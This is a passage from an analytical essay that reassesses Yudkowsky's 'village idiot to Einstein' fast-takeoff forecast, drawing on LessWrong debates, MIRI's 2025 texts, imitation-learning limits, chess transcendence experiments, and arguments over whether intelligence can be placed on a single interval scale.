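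Shortly before such a takeoff, the world's growth figures would look ordinary. So, as Scholl maintained, the absence of a doubling in 2025 is little evidence of whether takeoff will be slow. But a takeoff could also begin in a world that AI had barely changed and still be slow by Christiano's test, as long as it lasted about four years.

Yudkowsky disliked the test for a different reason. In his debate with Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everybody fell over dead within seconds. In that scenario output never doubles in a year, so a test based on Christiano's definition would never produce a result. Another LessWrong writer argued more generally that people could lose control of AI well before growth speeds up. If either of them is right, people who wait for the doublings before judging the old forecasts may never be able to judge them.

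The critics' simpler reply is that the old forecasts also covered the approach to takeoff. The month in Yudkowsky's chapter begins with AI at the level of the village idiot, and the former MIRI employee remembered an even lower starting point. Neither starting point involves a doubling of the world economy, and AI could spend ten years inside the human range before Christiano's test began. Scholl seems to have seen this possibility, because he asked Shlegeris whether he meant claims about progress before takeoff. Yudkowsky's reply in the thread suggests that Shlegeris did. Scholl's argument rightly leaves the speed of takeoff open, but it does not save claim C.

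### MIRI's texts of 2025

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, now mainly emphasizes how much room there is for intelligence above the human level. It set out its position in *The Problem*, which it published on its website in February 2025 and reposted on LessWrong on 5 August, not long before Yudkowsky's admission. *The Problem* lists as its first key point that there is no ceiling at the human level.

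As a minimum picture of superintelligence, MIRI now proposes a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, in place of the planet-sized brains of 2008. They would do about two hundred years of scientific work every week. MIRI grants that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, just as a car a hundred times faster would not let anyone shop a hundred times faster.

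MIRI still expects fast progress, but from a different starting point, an AI that can do the full range of things people do. It writes that systems with "human-level generality" are "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence, though it gives no figure for "quickly". It thinks AI is unlikely to get stuck for long at the level of the best scientists and engineers. It expects weaker AIs to show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. On this account, AI could take many years to go from the village idiot to Einstein, provided it then left the human range fast.

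Part of the case for a fast exit from the human range rests on faster transistors, larger memories and the limit the skull places on brain size. These are reasons to think AI could far surpass people, but they are weaker evidence of how soon it would. The argument that bears directly on timing is recursive self-improvement, which needs a system already good at research.

One sentence in *The Problem* comes closer to the old claim C, because it has AI far outstripping people as soon as it can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards. A critic on LessWrong objected that in most fields this has taken years and sometimes decades. A defender of the text replied in the comments that its basic point was that many people wrongly believe skilled humans are close to the top of the possible range, when specialized machines nearly always end up better than people at whatever both can do. The defender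 admitted that the wording overstated this and suggested saying that people usually become unable to compete "within just a handful of years" of AI becoming competitive with professionals. The critic thought that reasonable. The suggested version allows a handful of years just to pass the professionals, which is much longer than a month for the whole human range.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, also describes no sudden jump so far. In a passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book Review*, they define superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They write that AI "isn't there yet", though it is smarter than in 2023 and much smarter than in 2019. The book's online supplement concedes, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, that intelligence is not a simple quantity and that progress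 can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. It denies only that AI will conveniently hit a wall near the human range.

The supplement's page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably". It accepts that some measures of AI progress have risen smoothly, and compares them with nuclear fission, where a smooth change in one number can have drastic results. If each neutron in a chain reaction leads to 0.99 new ones, fewer than one in twenty thousand of the original number remain after a thousand rounds, but if each leads to 1.01, there are about twenty-one thousand times as many. In 2008 Yudkowsky made this comparison alongside the claim that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny. On the supplement's page, the speed comes entirely from crossing the threshold, wherever that lies, and doesn't depend on the size of that gap. MIRI has not withdrawn the general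 claim about speed, and a September 2026 copy of its own page still includes the sentence about human-level generality quickly leading to superintelligence.

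## The case that learning from human text held models near human level

Some defenders of the forecast accept that language models have been slow to cross the human range, but attribute this to how developers train them. Thane Ruthenis argued this in the 2025 LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's admission. He granted that AI had not done "the thing in this chart", but he did not think this showed a vast distance between dull and clever minds. In his view, language models learn by imitating human writing, or by something close to imitation, which gets them to a roughly human level very quickly but helps them much less after that. He still expected a different kind of AI to behave much as the diagram suggests.

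On this view, claim C was wrong about language models but may still be right about whatever replaces them. Yudkowsky and his circle failed to foresee the quirks of one technology, which Ruthenis considered a fairly minor mistake.

### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, its weights, which they set at random, so at first it produces gibberish. They feed it passages from an enormous collection of mostly human-written text. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that the writer actually used. It then calculates a penalty, the loss:

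loss = −log(probability the network gave to the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the network gave the actual token a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens.

The pretraining loss does not measure whether a text is true or clever. Suppose that 70% of the people who write "The capital of Australia is" go on to write "Canberra", the right answer, and 30% write "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% has an average loss of 1.39. Because pretraining lowers the loss, it favours the first model, which reproduces people's mistakes as often as people make them.

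With unlimited data, an ideal learner ends up with the average behaviour of the people it learns from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that if it picks answers at random, each as often as those people would give it, it can't do better overall than the best of them, much as a class's average mark can't exceed its top mark. The proof assumes that everyone in the group is equally likely to have supplied any given answer. This result is the clearest reason to expect imitation to stop near the human level, although the proof no longer applies after a small change in how a model picks its answers.

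Ruthenis's argument also depends on the supply of text. Developers can get enough text to train a model to imitate an ordinary person by copying the internet. Text that shows a brilliant person thinking is much harder to find. A great physicist writes few papers, and a paper usually leaves out the months of false starts. Once developers have used the easily available text, they have to create better text or invent other training methods, and each gain takes new research.

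If this is right, models climbed quickly from GPT-2 to GPT-4 because people had already written so much for them to copy. That climb would then be a poor measure for the rest of the scale, and the estimate that the lower gap is less than 1.7 times the upper one would be little evidence of how far apart the village idiot and Einstein are.

### Ruthenis and Greenblatt

Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, replied that he saw no clear sign of such a slowdown in the measurements. His main example was the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon had risen smoothly while developers were rapidly scaling up pretraining, through GPT-4, and had continued to rise smoothly afterwards, if anything somewhat faster.

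Ruthenis answered that this was the wrong thing to measure, because he was talking about the training of a single model. During training, he argued, a model climbs quickly from random weights to roughly human level because pretraining is a simple trick that developers can apply by adding computing power. Beyond that point, they have to improve the method by hand, over years. In the old fast-takeoff scenario, by contrast, one training loop would take a system from random weights to human level and on to superintelligence with no change of method.

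Greenblatt responded that performance rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, as long as developers use that power well. Each tenfold increase in computing power then produces roughly the same gain, whether performance is below or above the human level.

This relation creates a problem for Ruthenis's argument that the two of them did not discuss. Suppose it also holds within a single training run, on a fixed set of chips, for 100 days. The model would gain as much between day 1 and day 10 as between day 10 and day 100, and another gain of the same size would take until day 1,000. Its progress would look fast at first and then slow even if it had never trained on human text. To show that human text causes the slowdown, one would need to find a bend in the curve near the human level, and Greenblatt's evidence suggests there isn't one. Ruthenis vaguely recalled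 that the loss follows an S-shaped curve during training, which might have helped his case, but he withdrew the remark after looking it up.

Greenblatt's evidence also has a gap, because it plots the time horizon against calendar time, and spending on AI was growing throughout. If every step after GPT-4 took twice as much research as the one before, and laboratories doubled their research to match, the line would stay straight. Ruthenis could therefore still be right that each step now needs more human ingenuity. Testing that claim would require a measure of research effort, which neither of them offered. Greenblatt also granted that pretraining had brought lower returns recently.

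### Whether the best writers set a limit

Yudkowsky had argued two years earlier, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), that human ability does not limit what pretraining rewards. He imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The page's writer only has to multiply two primes, such as 53 and 61, to get 3,233. A model that reads the page from left to right has to factorize 3,233 to predict what follows. With very large primes, no person or computer today can do this.

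Much ordinary text has the same property. Scientists writing up an experiment only have to report what happened, but predicting their results section would require knowing how the experiment came out. Foreseeing a person's exact slip of the tongue would require understanding the speaker very well, even though making the slip takes no skill. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* repeats the point against the common belief that the smartest people who wrote the training text tend to limit the model.

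Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disputed some of his steps, especially his statement that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Being human is not a task with a fixed top score. They also pointed out that the best possible score on a task is weak evidence of the score a real system will reach. These objections do not refute the narrower claim that the loss continues to reward better prediction after a model has passed human level.

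However, learning to make the hardest predictions may reduce a model's average loss very little. Suppose that one line in ten million is a factorization puzzle, and that solving it would cut the loss on that line by 100. The average loss over all lines would fall by only 0.00001. Better grammar that cut the loss on every line by 0.1 would reduce the average ten thousand times as much. A model with limited size and training time will mostly learn what is common in its text. Ruthenis's explanation is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's essay, as long as Ruthenis claims only that learning superhuman skill from human text takes a lot of compute, and not that it is impossible.

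### Models that outdo their teachers

The proof in *Transcendence* no longer applies if a model always gives its most probable answer. Developers control how often it does so with a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model in the Australian example outputs "Sydney" 30% of the time. Close to zero, it always outputs "Canberra". This is in effect a majority vote among the people it learned from, and it makes the model more reliable than they are.

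Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small language models to predict the next move in game records from the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models received neither the rules nor a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

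At a temperature near zero, the models trained on games by chess players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, well above anyone in their data. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by about two percentage points in the average position, but by more than five in some, presumably where weak players often blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so choosing the most likely move cancels their errors.

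The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that more than random errors separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. Stronger players' moves also varied less, so a vote had less to correct.

This pattern gives the imitation explanation some support, since copying helped a great deal at the bottom of the range and stopped helping further up. But the model that could learn from players rated 1500 played little or no better than the one limited to players rated 1000. Better data alone made almost no difference, which fits poorly with Ruthenis's emphasis on data quality. The models had only 50 million weights, which may have held all of them back.

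A vote also fails when the majority is wrong. In 1904, physicists voting on the nature of space and time would have rejected what Einstein published the next year. The researchers similarly caution that their result offers no evidence that a model could find new solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues describe two further ways a model can outdo its teachers. They built an artificial world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts with partly false beliefs about it, and trained the language model GPT-2 on text generated by these experts. Voting worked well here. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts but made independent errors, a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

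Real people often share the same misconceptions, so the researchers also examined what happens when experts write mostly about what they know. If lawyers write more about law than other people do, a model that completes a legal text in the usual way will tend to give a lawyer's answer. The model can then match both a lawyer on law and a cryptographer on cryptography, which few people can do.

The remaining way a model could surpass the experts it learns from is to combine facts that different experts know. Suppose one expert knows that a woman was born in a certain town, and another knows which country the town is in. A model that has learned both facts may be able to name the country she was born in, although neither expert could.

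All three methods can make a model outperform every individual in its data. But the first two limit it to what those people collectively knew, and the third takes it only as far as it can combine their knowledge. So if human text sets a practical ceiling, it is probably closer to the knowledge of humanity as a whole than to that of one average person. That ceiling is far above Einstein in broad factual knowledge but may be below him in original physics.

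### Knowledge in place of intelligence

Another participant in the 2025 thread tentatively suggested that the crossing was slow because performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and a huge amount of knowledge can make up for mediocre intelligence. In this account, language models' enormous knowledge, including methods for solving problems, hides their other limitations. The explanation doesn't depend on a shortage of expert text. The participant thought it applied even to reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of steps before answering.

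On this account, developers have mostly been adding knowledge, which improves performance less than adding intelligence would. Suppose, for example, that doubling a model's intelligence adds 20 points to its score, while doubling its knowledge adds 2. A laboratory that can only add knowledge needs ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much knowledge, to gain 20 points. Its models would move slowly through the human range even if a small increase in intelligence separated the village idiot from Einstein.

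The participant proposed measuring intelligence by how much data a learner needs to pick up a concept or reach a given level of skill, which researchers call sample efficiency. People are far ahead of models by this measure. The Lichess archive behind the chess experiment contained about a billion games. A model that learned from only one in a hundred of them would still have used ten million games, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. The comparison slightly overstates the human advantage, since a human beginner sees the board and usually has somebody to explain the rules.

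How efficient a language model looks also depends on whether we count its pretraining. A trained model can often use an invented word correctly after one example, which looks very efficient if we count only that example and very inefficient if we count all the pretraining. The participant averaged all of the training over everything the model learns, which is reasonable, but evolution also spent a long time preparing human brains to learn.

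Another commenter doubted that intelligence and knowledge can be separated so neatly. In experiments, human infants differ from chimpanzees more clearly in how readily they copy others than in general problem-solving skill. People also find it hard to transfer skill from one field to a distant one, and some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their own subject. If much of human intelligence consists of accumulated methods, then models' knowledge is part of intelligence rather than a substitute for it. The person who proposed the distinction had also wondered about this.

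This commenter also thought that poor sample efficiency in today's game-playing programs proved little. Researchers have rarely tried to improve it, because a program can easily generate more games by playing against itself. Size also matters, since larger networks learn more from the same data. The commenter put game-playing networks at about a hundredth the size of language models, and language models at perhaps a tenth to a hundredth the size of a brain, which would make the game-playing networks a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of a brain. Nobody knows how much of the difference in efficiency would remain if the programs were as large as brains.

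The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a thought experiment that would test the explanation more directly. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and asking it hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, while a person with the same books would succeed after weeks or months.

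His reason is that a model's weights stay fixed while it reads its prompt. A person's brain changes during study, so a sentence that was gibberish on Monday can make sense on Friday. The model passes the text through a limited number of layers for each token it produces, and it has to understand matrices before it can understand concepts that build on them. Byrnes argues that there are too few layers for so many steps. The model can write notes, but he thinks it would understand them no better than the textbook.

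The main reply to Byrnes was that notes help more than he allows. Once a model has worked out an idea, it can write a clear explanation, which enters at the first layer when the model next runs. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, might teach it to write the kind of explanation it learns best from. Another participant pointed to a method from the company Sakana AI that turns a document directly into changes to a model's weights, but Byrnes did not agree that this was the kind of learning he meant.

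Nobody has run the experiment, so it is not yet evidence for either side. The critic who defended note-taking agreed that current models would fail, and disagreed mainly about whether scaling them up would fix the problem. If a future model passed, it would be much harder to argue that models' vast knowledge hides a weak ability to learn.

### What the defence predicts about other AI

Ruthenis said little about what an AI that does not depend on imitation would look like, but Byrnes describes one in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He writes that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, which gives them strong abilities quickly but has a "natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge. He expects a later kind of AI to learn in a way more like the human brain. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua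 did, but a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it.

An AI of this later kind would have to build its abilities from nothing, so most of the research would go into making it useful at all. Byrnes argues that anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from becoming useful. He estimates that going from a seemingly irrelevant AI to a superintelligent one would take up to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years of calendar time. A single training run might even be enough. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The scenario does not require recursive self-improvement, though that could speed up the last part.

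The human brain is good evidence that a system can reach Einstein's level without pretraining on the internet. It is weaker evidence that such a system would quickly go further, because every human brain so far has stayed within the human range. Byrnes replies that a machine could run faster, have more neurons and be copied. He also considers the objection that developers might use these advantages earlier to make up for other weaknesses, leaving none for a sudden leap. He answers that something specific would have to hold such an AI back, and he can't see what. Nobody has built such a system, so his failure to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that none exists.

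Language models offer a partial test of this argument. Laboratories now also train them using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and learns from the attempts that pass. A correct solution earns the reward even if no human has written it. If human text was the main limit on models, they should improve faster on these problems than on those where developers still depend on human examples.

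But neither Ruthenis nor Byrnes treats reinforcement learning as a real departure from imitation. Ruthenis considers it less general than imitation and less efficient in its use of computing power. A later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes it as a "thin layer" on top of the model. Rapid gains from reinforcement learning would fit the imitation explanation, and slow gains could be blamed on the method, so it is hard to see what result from a language model would count against their view.

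This explanation of why the old forecast failed also came late. Yudkowsky's 2008 illustration was about AI in general and made no exception for machines that learn from people. In his 2023 essay, he warned readers not to assume that text prediction stops at the human level, and gave them no reason to expect years of near-human models. *Foom & Doom 1* appeared a couple of months before Yudkowsky's admission, but more than two years after GPT-4. The explanation may still be correct, but its supporters can't claim to have predicted the slow crossing.

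Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, even with reinforcement learning, and that a different kind of AI will go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within about two years. He would be wrong if language models reached superintelligence, or if their successor spent five years in the human range first.

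## The case against a single scale of intelligence

Critics who make the argument about imitation assume that an AI has a place on Yudkowsky's line and that the only question is how fast it is moving. Other critics reject the line. They say that AI models are too uneven to rank against people in a single order, and that even a correct ranking would not show how far apart two minds are.

### Abilities that no person combines

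In *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, posted in May 2025, the LessWrong user Expertium (2025) asked people to give up charts like Yudkowsky's after a small experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked for a text of exactly 269 words, the model wrote 401. It also couldn't order a pizza, and it needed hundreds of hours and a lot of help to get through a Pokémon game. Yet it could write Python code and use dozens of languages. Expertium could not imagine any upbringing that would give a human this mix of abilities.

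Performance far above humans on some tasks and far below them on others is called jaggedness. The post says its writer had expected language models to improve at about the same rate on every task, in which case one line would have been good enough.

The examples are dated. A commenter on the post soon reported that OpenAI's o3 had managed the 269-word task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is now too old for its failures to be good evidence about current models. The first version of the post also wrongly implied that Gemini could not finish Pokémon at all. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the word count was an odd test because language models produce tokens rather than words. He compared it to asking a person to talk until they had said 269 words beginning with T.

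Expertium answered that the point was how sharply a model's ability can change from one task to a closely related one, not how difficult the task was. The argument can stand without the 2025 examples, but only if newer models show similarly sharp changes.

Animals are hard to rank for the same reason. The New Atlantis, in a discussion of the technology writer Kevin Kelly, calls it meaningless to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent, since each has abilities that suit its way of life. One LessWrong commenter bet that a chimpanzee would beat an athletic human at choosing a route through the branches of a tree, a task that is mental as well as physical.

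The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the fullest version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are a great many possible goals and environments, so anyone who wants to place a mind on a single scale has to list the kinds of task, score the mind on each, and decide how much each should count. One formula might give an AI an intelligence of 3.56, they write, but there will always be another formula, about as plausible, that gives a very different result.

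Suppose a person scores 50 on each of two tasks, while an AI scores 90 on one and 20 on the other. The AI is ahead by 55 to 50 if the tasks count equally, but behind by 37.5 to 50 if its weak task counts three times as much as its strong one.

Some rankings hold under almost any choice of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept, for example, that a chess program is narrower than a human being by nearly every plausible measure. The weights matter most when a system is far better than people at some things and far worse at others, as language models have been for years. A scale from village idiot to Einstein is therefore least reliable in the range where people want to use it.

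The paper contrasts "familiar intelligence", which works or behaves like ours, with "strange intelligence", which does not. Strangeness is a matter of degree. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, and AI is stranger than either. Chilson had developed the idea in unpublished work, where she argued for dropping the scale from subhuman through human-grade to superhuman. Her supervisor, Schwitzgebel, described that work in a blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023).

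The two philosophers expect even the most capable systems to keep making mistakes that look absurd to people. They point to image-labeling programs, which can mislabel a picture after changes that people wouldn't notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that these programs were responding consistently to image features that people cannot see, although critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs had learned nothing real. People fall for optical illusions too, and nobody takes that as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

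If that is right, neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant answer from GPT-4 was ever good evidence of where it ranked relative to the village idiot. Likewise, the 269-word task showed that Gemini's abilities were uneven, but it was weak evidence of how capable Gemini was overall.

### What "a tiny gap" requires

Even if people agreed on the order, Yudkowsky's drawing also shows distances, and numbers can express distances only on some kinds of scale.

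An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, which don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as the Kelvin scale does, so it makes sense to call one value twice another.

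The statement that the village idiot is very close to Einstein compares two differences:

relative size of the human range = (Einstein − village idiot) ÷ (village idiot − chimpanzee)

On an interval scale this fraction has a definite value, because changing the unit and the zero point doesn't affect it. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies every number by 1.8 and adds 32. The 32 cancels when one temperature is subtracted from another, and the 1.8 cancels when one difference is divided by another. On an ordinal scale, any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid, so the fraction can take any positive value. The claim that "the gap is tiny" therefore needs at least an interval scale.

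In an invented example, model A performs like a chimpanzee, model B like the village idiot and model C like Einstein, and they score 2, 8 and 10 on some test. The other rows of the table relabel those scores without changing their order.

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Model C | A to B | B to C (human range) | Human range ÷ A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
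| 2 to the power of the score | 4 | 256 | 1,024 | 252 | 768 | 3.05 |
| Logarithm of the score (base 2) | 1 | 3 | 3.32 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

On the original scores, the human range is a third the size of the lower gap. It is three times the size of that gap in the next row and about a sixth of its size in the last row. The test results alone give no reason to prefer one row over the others.

The choice of scale would change a forecast considerably. If model B came out six years after model A, a forecaster who assumed steady progress would expect model C two years later on the original scores, eighteen years later on the stretched scale, and one year later on the compressed scale. The LessWrong reader who in 2023 gave AI about a year to reach Einstein's level was making this kind of calculation, which treats the drawing as an interval scale.

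Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. Such a scale would need a tight link between the test result and what the test measures, and another between what the test measures and the ability people care about. Both links are tight in sprinting, so someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. But someone who answers six questions correctly when a classmate answers four is not 50% better at mathematics.

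Competitive games come closest to an exception. Chess ratings are based on a measure of strength that has a true zero, and a player who doubles in strength on this measure doubles the odds of beating any given opponent. This works because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at it. In programming, by contrast, a model that outscores another in 999 contests out of 1,000 is not necessarily 999 times better, because a small but very consistent advantage would produce the same record.

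### One record of progress, two curves

Two widely used measures of AI progress show how much the shape of a graph depends on its vertical axis. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress looks roughly like a straight line. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons, which curve sharply upwards. According to Lewis, the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different axes.

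Both methods use nearly the same formula. In Epoch's version it is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

If the slope is 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty should score 27%, a model level with it 50%, and a model two units above it 88%. Epoch estimates the abilities that best fit thousands of benchmark scores. The distance between two models therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating ability to score.

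Lewis concedes that switching every benchmark to the same new curve would leave the broad trend intact. He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, analysts can use the scores to rank models but not to measure the gaps between them.

METR measures difficulty as the logarithm of the time a skilled human needs for a task, and ability as the logarithm of the model's time horizon. The time horizon therefore grows exponentially when ability rises linearly. On METR's tasks, the horizon roughly doubles with each six-percentage-point increase in the share of tasks completed. If four successive models completed 40%, 46%, 52% and 58% of the tasks, their horizons might be one, two, four and eight hours. The same results would look like steady improvement on a chart of percentages and like a takeoff on a chart of hours.

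The sizes of the gaps between real AI models also depend on the measure. Many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch's researchers calculated that the step to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large, and in time horizons it was about thirty times as large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has more than double the time horizon of Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

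That seems absurd to Lewis, who suspects that the straight line is closer to the truth. He suggests that people need exponentially more time as a task gets harder for them, so the steep curve mostly reflects how humans work. He also allows that time may be the right measure and our intuitions may be wrong.

In that case the human range has to stretch as well. A child, an average adult and a research mathematician would differ by many orders of magnitude. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. If the scale measures time in this way, Einstein is far to the right of his colleagues, and an AI could be a hundred times better than the average expert and still be far from him. So people who take the steep curve at face value as evidence of a coming takeoff cannot consistently place humans close together, as Yudkowsky does.

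A defender of that spacing could answer that people can compare some gaps without units. Lewis himself says almost anyone can see that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States. The chimpanzee may be just as obviously further from the village idiot than the village idiot is from Einstein. But Hofstadter did not find this obvious, and Anna Salamon thought it less clear if the line showed what minds accomplish. Such judgements might show that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is the smaller one, but they can hardly show that it is tiny.

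### Why IQ tests do not transfer

Language models now score above the human average on some IQ tests, but that doesn't show that IQ can measure humans and AI on a single scale. An IQ test consists of a few kinds of puzzle, which are informative because people who do well on them also tend to do well at school, at work and on quite different mental tests. Psychologists established those correlations by studying humans, so they may not hold for language models.

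Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this is at best a fact about one species. For example, people with large vocabularies have usually worked out many words from context, which takes some reasoning, so their scores on a vocabulary test are some evidence of how well they reason. A language model has a huge vocabulary because its developers trained it on a huge amount of text. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe reported that a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project, had beaten the average human score on some IQ tests, though it could only answer a few standard types of question.

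Language models have something like an IQ of their own, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Lewis attributes this to the models being similar to one another, as human brains are. He expects the correlations would be much weaker if people took the models' benchmarks and models took the people's tests. He regards jaggedness as the mismatch between a human axis and an AI axis, neither of which is the true one. A bat studying humans might likewise find their abilities jagged, with excellent vision and very poor sonar.

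Researchers disagree on how many dimensions are needed to describe the abilities of language models. The *ADELE technical blog* lists a 2023 analysis that found three underlying abilities, another from the same year that found one, and a 2025 analysis by Epoch that found two. It attributes the disagreement partly to the researchers studying different generations of models.

Even if IQ applied to AI, it would not measure how far apart two levels of intelligence are. Test makers rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 because they chose that curve.

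### In defence of the picture

Steven Byrnes replied to Expertium that such graphs can still teach something useful, and that people misread many other diagrams too. But he objected to the "you are here" dot that Tim Urban had recently added to his version. This distinction seems sensible, because a teacher needs only empty space to the right of Einstein to show that minds beyond his are possible. A dot for present-day AI gives a single position to a model with uneven abilities, and encourages readers to measure how far it has left to go.

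Byrnes also recommended *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody that purports to prove machines can never be larger than people. It argues that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because largeness might mean height, weight or volume, and humans vary in all of them. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the same joke. An ocean liner is larger than a person by all these measures. Similarly, an AI that outdid people at every task would be more capable than they are, however the tasks were weighted.

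The parody is a good answer to the claim that AI cannot surpass people because intelligence has many dimensions, but it doesn't justify the distances on the chart. Even for size, "how much larger?" has no single answer, because a statue with a man's proportions and ten times his height has a thousand times his volume.

A commenter under the LessWrong post expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better than humans at almost everything in less than five years, and thought one line would then describe the change reasonably well. Another commenter asked how long it would be before AI was vastly better than human experts at one task and "merely far above them" at another. Expertium maintained that a one-dimensional scale would be a poor description even if AI surpassed people broadly and soon.

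The commenter is probably right about the beginning and end of such a period, when nearly every weighting would give the same result. But Yudkowsky's forecast was about the time in between, when different weightings give different results. A defence that allows almost five years also keeps the single scale only by giving up the claim that AI would cross the human range almost at once.

AGI Friday's essay also makes an argument based on power. Humans can irrigate deserts, wipe out diseases and drive a car on the moon. Chimpanzees are better than humans at a few mental tasks, but the essay argues that this no longer matters much, because chimpanzees survive only as long as humans let them. By the same reasoning, an AI powerful enough to reshape the world would be above us in the sense that matters, even if it still had odd weaknesses.

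Ranking by power does put humans above chimpanzees without any table of weights. But that power belongs to the species, with its tools, books and institutions. Without them, Einstein could not have irrigated a desert either, and even with them he had less power to reshape the world than many politicians of ordinary intelligence. Ranking by power therefore gives no reason to place him either just to the right of the village idiot or far to the right.

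The philosopher Kenny Easwaran helped develop the essay's argument but disagreed with part of it. He expects that even very skilled AIs will do some things that are plainly stupid and bad for them. He thinks they could learn to avoid their weak points, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but that an AI attempting something very ambitious will still run into some of them. He still sees a risk of human extinction, but thinks the danger would look stranger than in the usual stories, where the AI solves every problem smoothly.

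### What is left of the three claims

Claim A, that intelligence could go far beyond Einstein's, does not require a single scale of intelligence. People can restate it as the claim that an AI could greatly outperform the best humans at most of the tasks that matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is much more likely to combine superhuman strengths with lasting weaknesses than to outdo people at virtually everything, but they do not show that the second outcome is impossible. And a machine far better than any human at science and persuasion could be dangerous even if it never learned manual tasks such as folding laundry.

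Claim B, that human brains are similar in design, is about genes and the parts of the brain, so the uneven abilities of AI models do not affect it. Yudkowsky's comparison of the human range to a small dot on the way up from the amoeba is more open to challenge, because it is about distance on a scale of intelligence.

Claim C no longer has a single crossing time. If the crossing begins when a machine first beats people at any mental task and ends when people no longer win at any, it began with the calculator or earlier and takes many decades. Averaging over tasks might give a few years or a few months, depending on how the tasks are weighted. There may also be no recognisable moment when AI is at the human level. Susan Schneider, the philosopher whose work the strange intelligence paper extends, warns that people who expect an AI that behaves just like a person to come before superintelligence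 could be caught off guard.

For a single task, though, measuring the crossing time requires only a ranking, because relabelling the scores while keeping their order doesn't change the dates on which the crossing starts and ends. The release dates of models B and C in the table are the same whichever row one uses. The objection does rule out predicting the time between those releases from the size of the gap between their scores.

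## How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky drew the village idiot beside Einstein because human brains have nearly the same design. Many critics of the drawing agree that the designs are similar but deny that this makes people perform alike.

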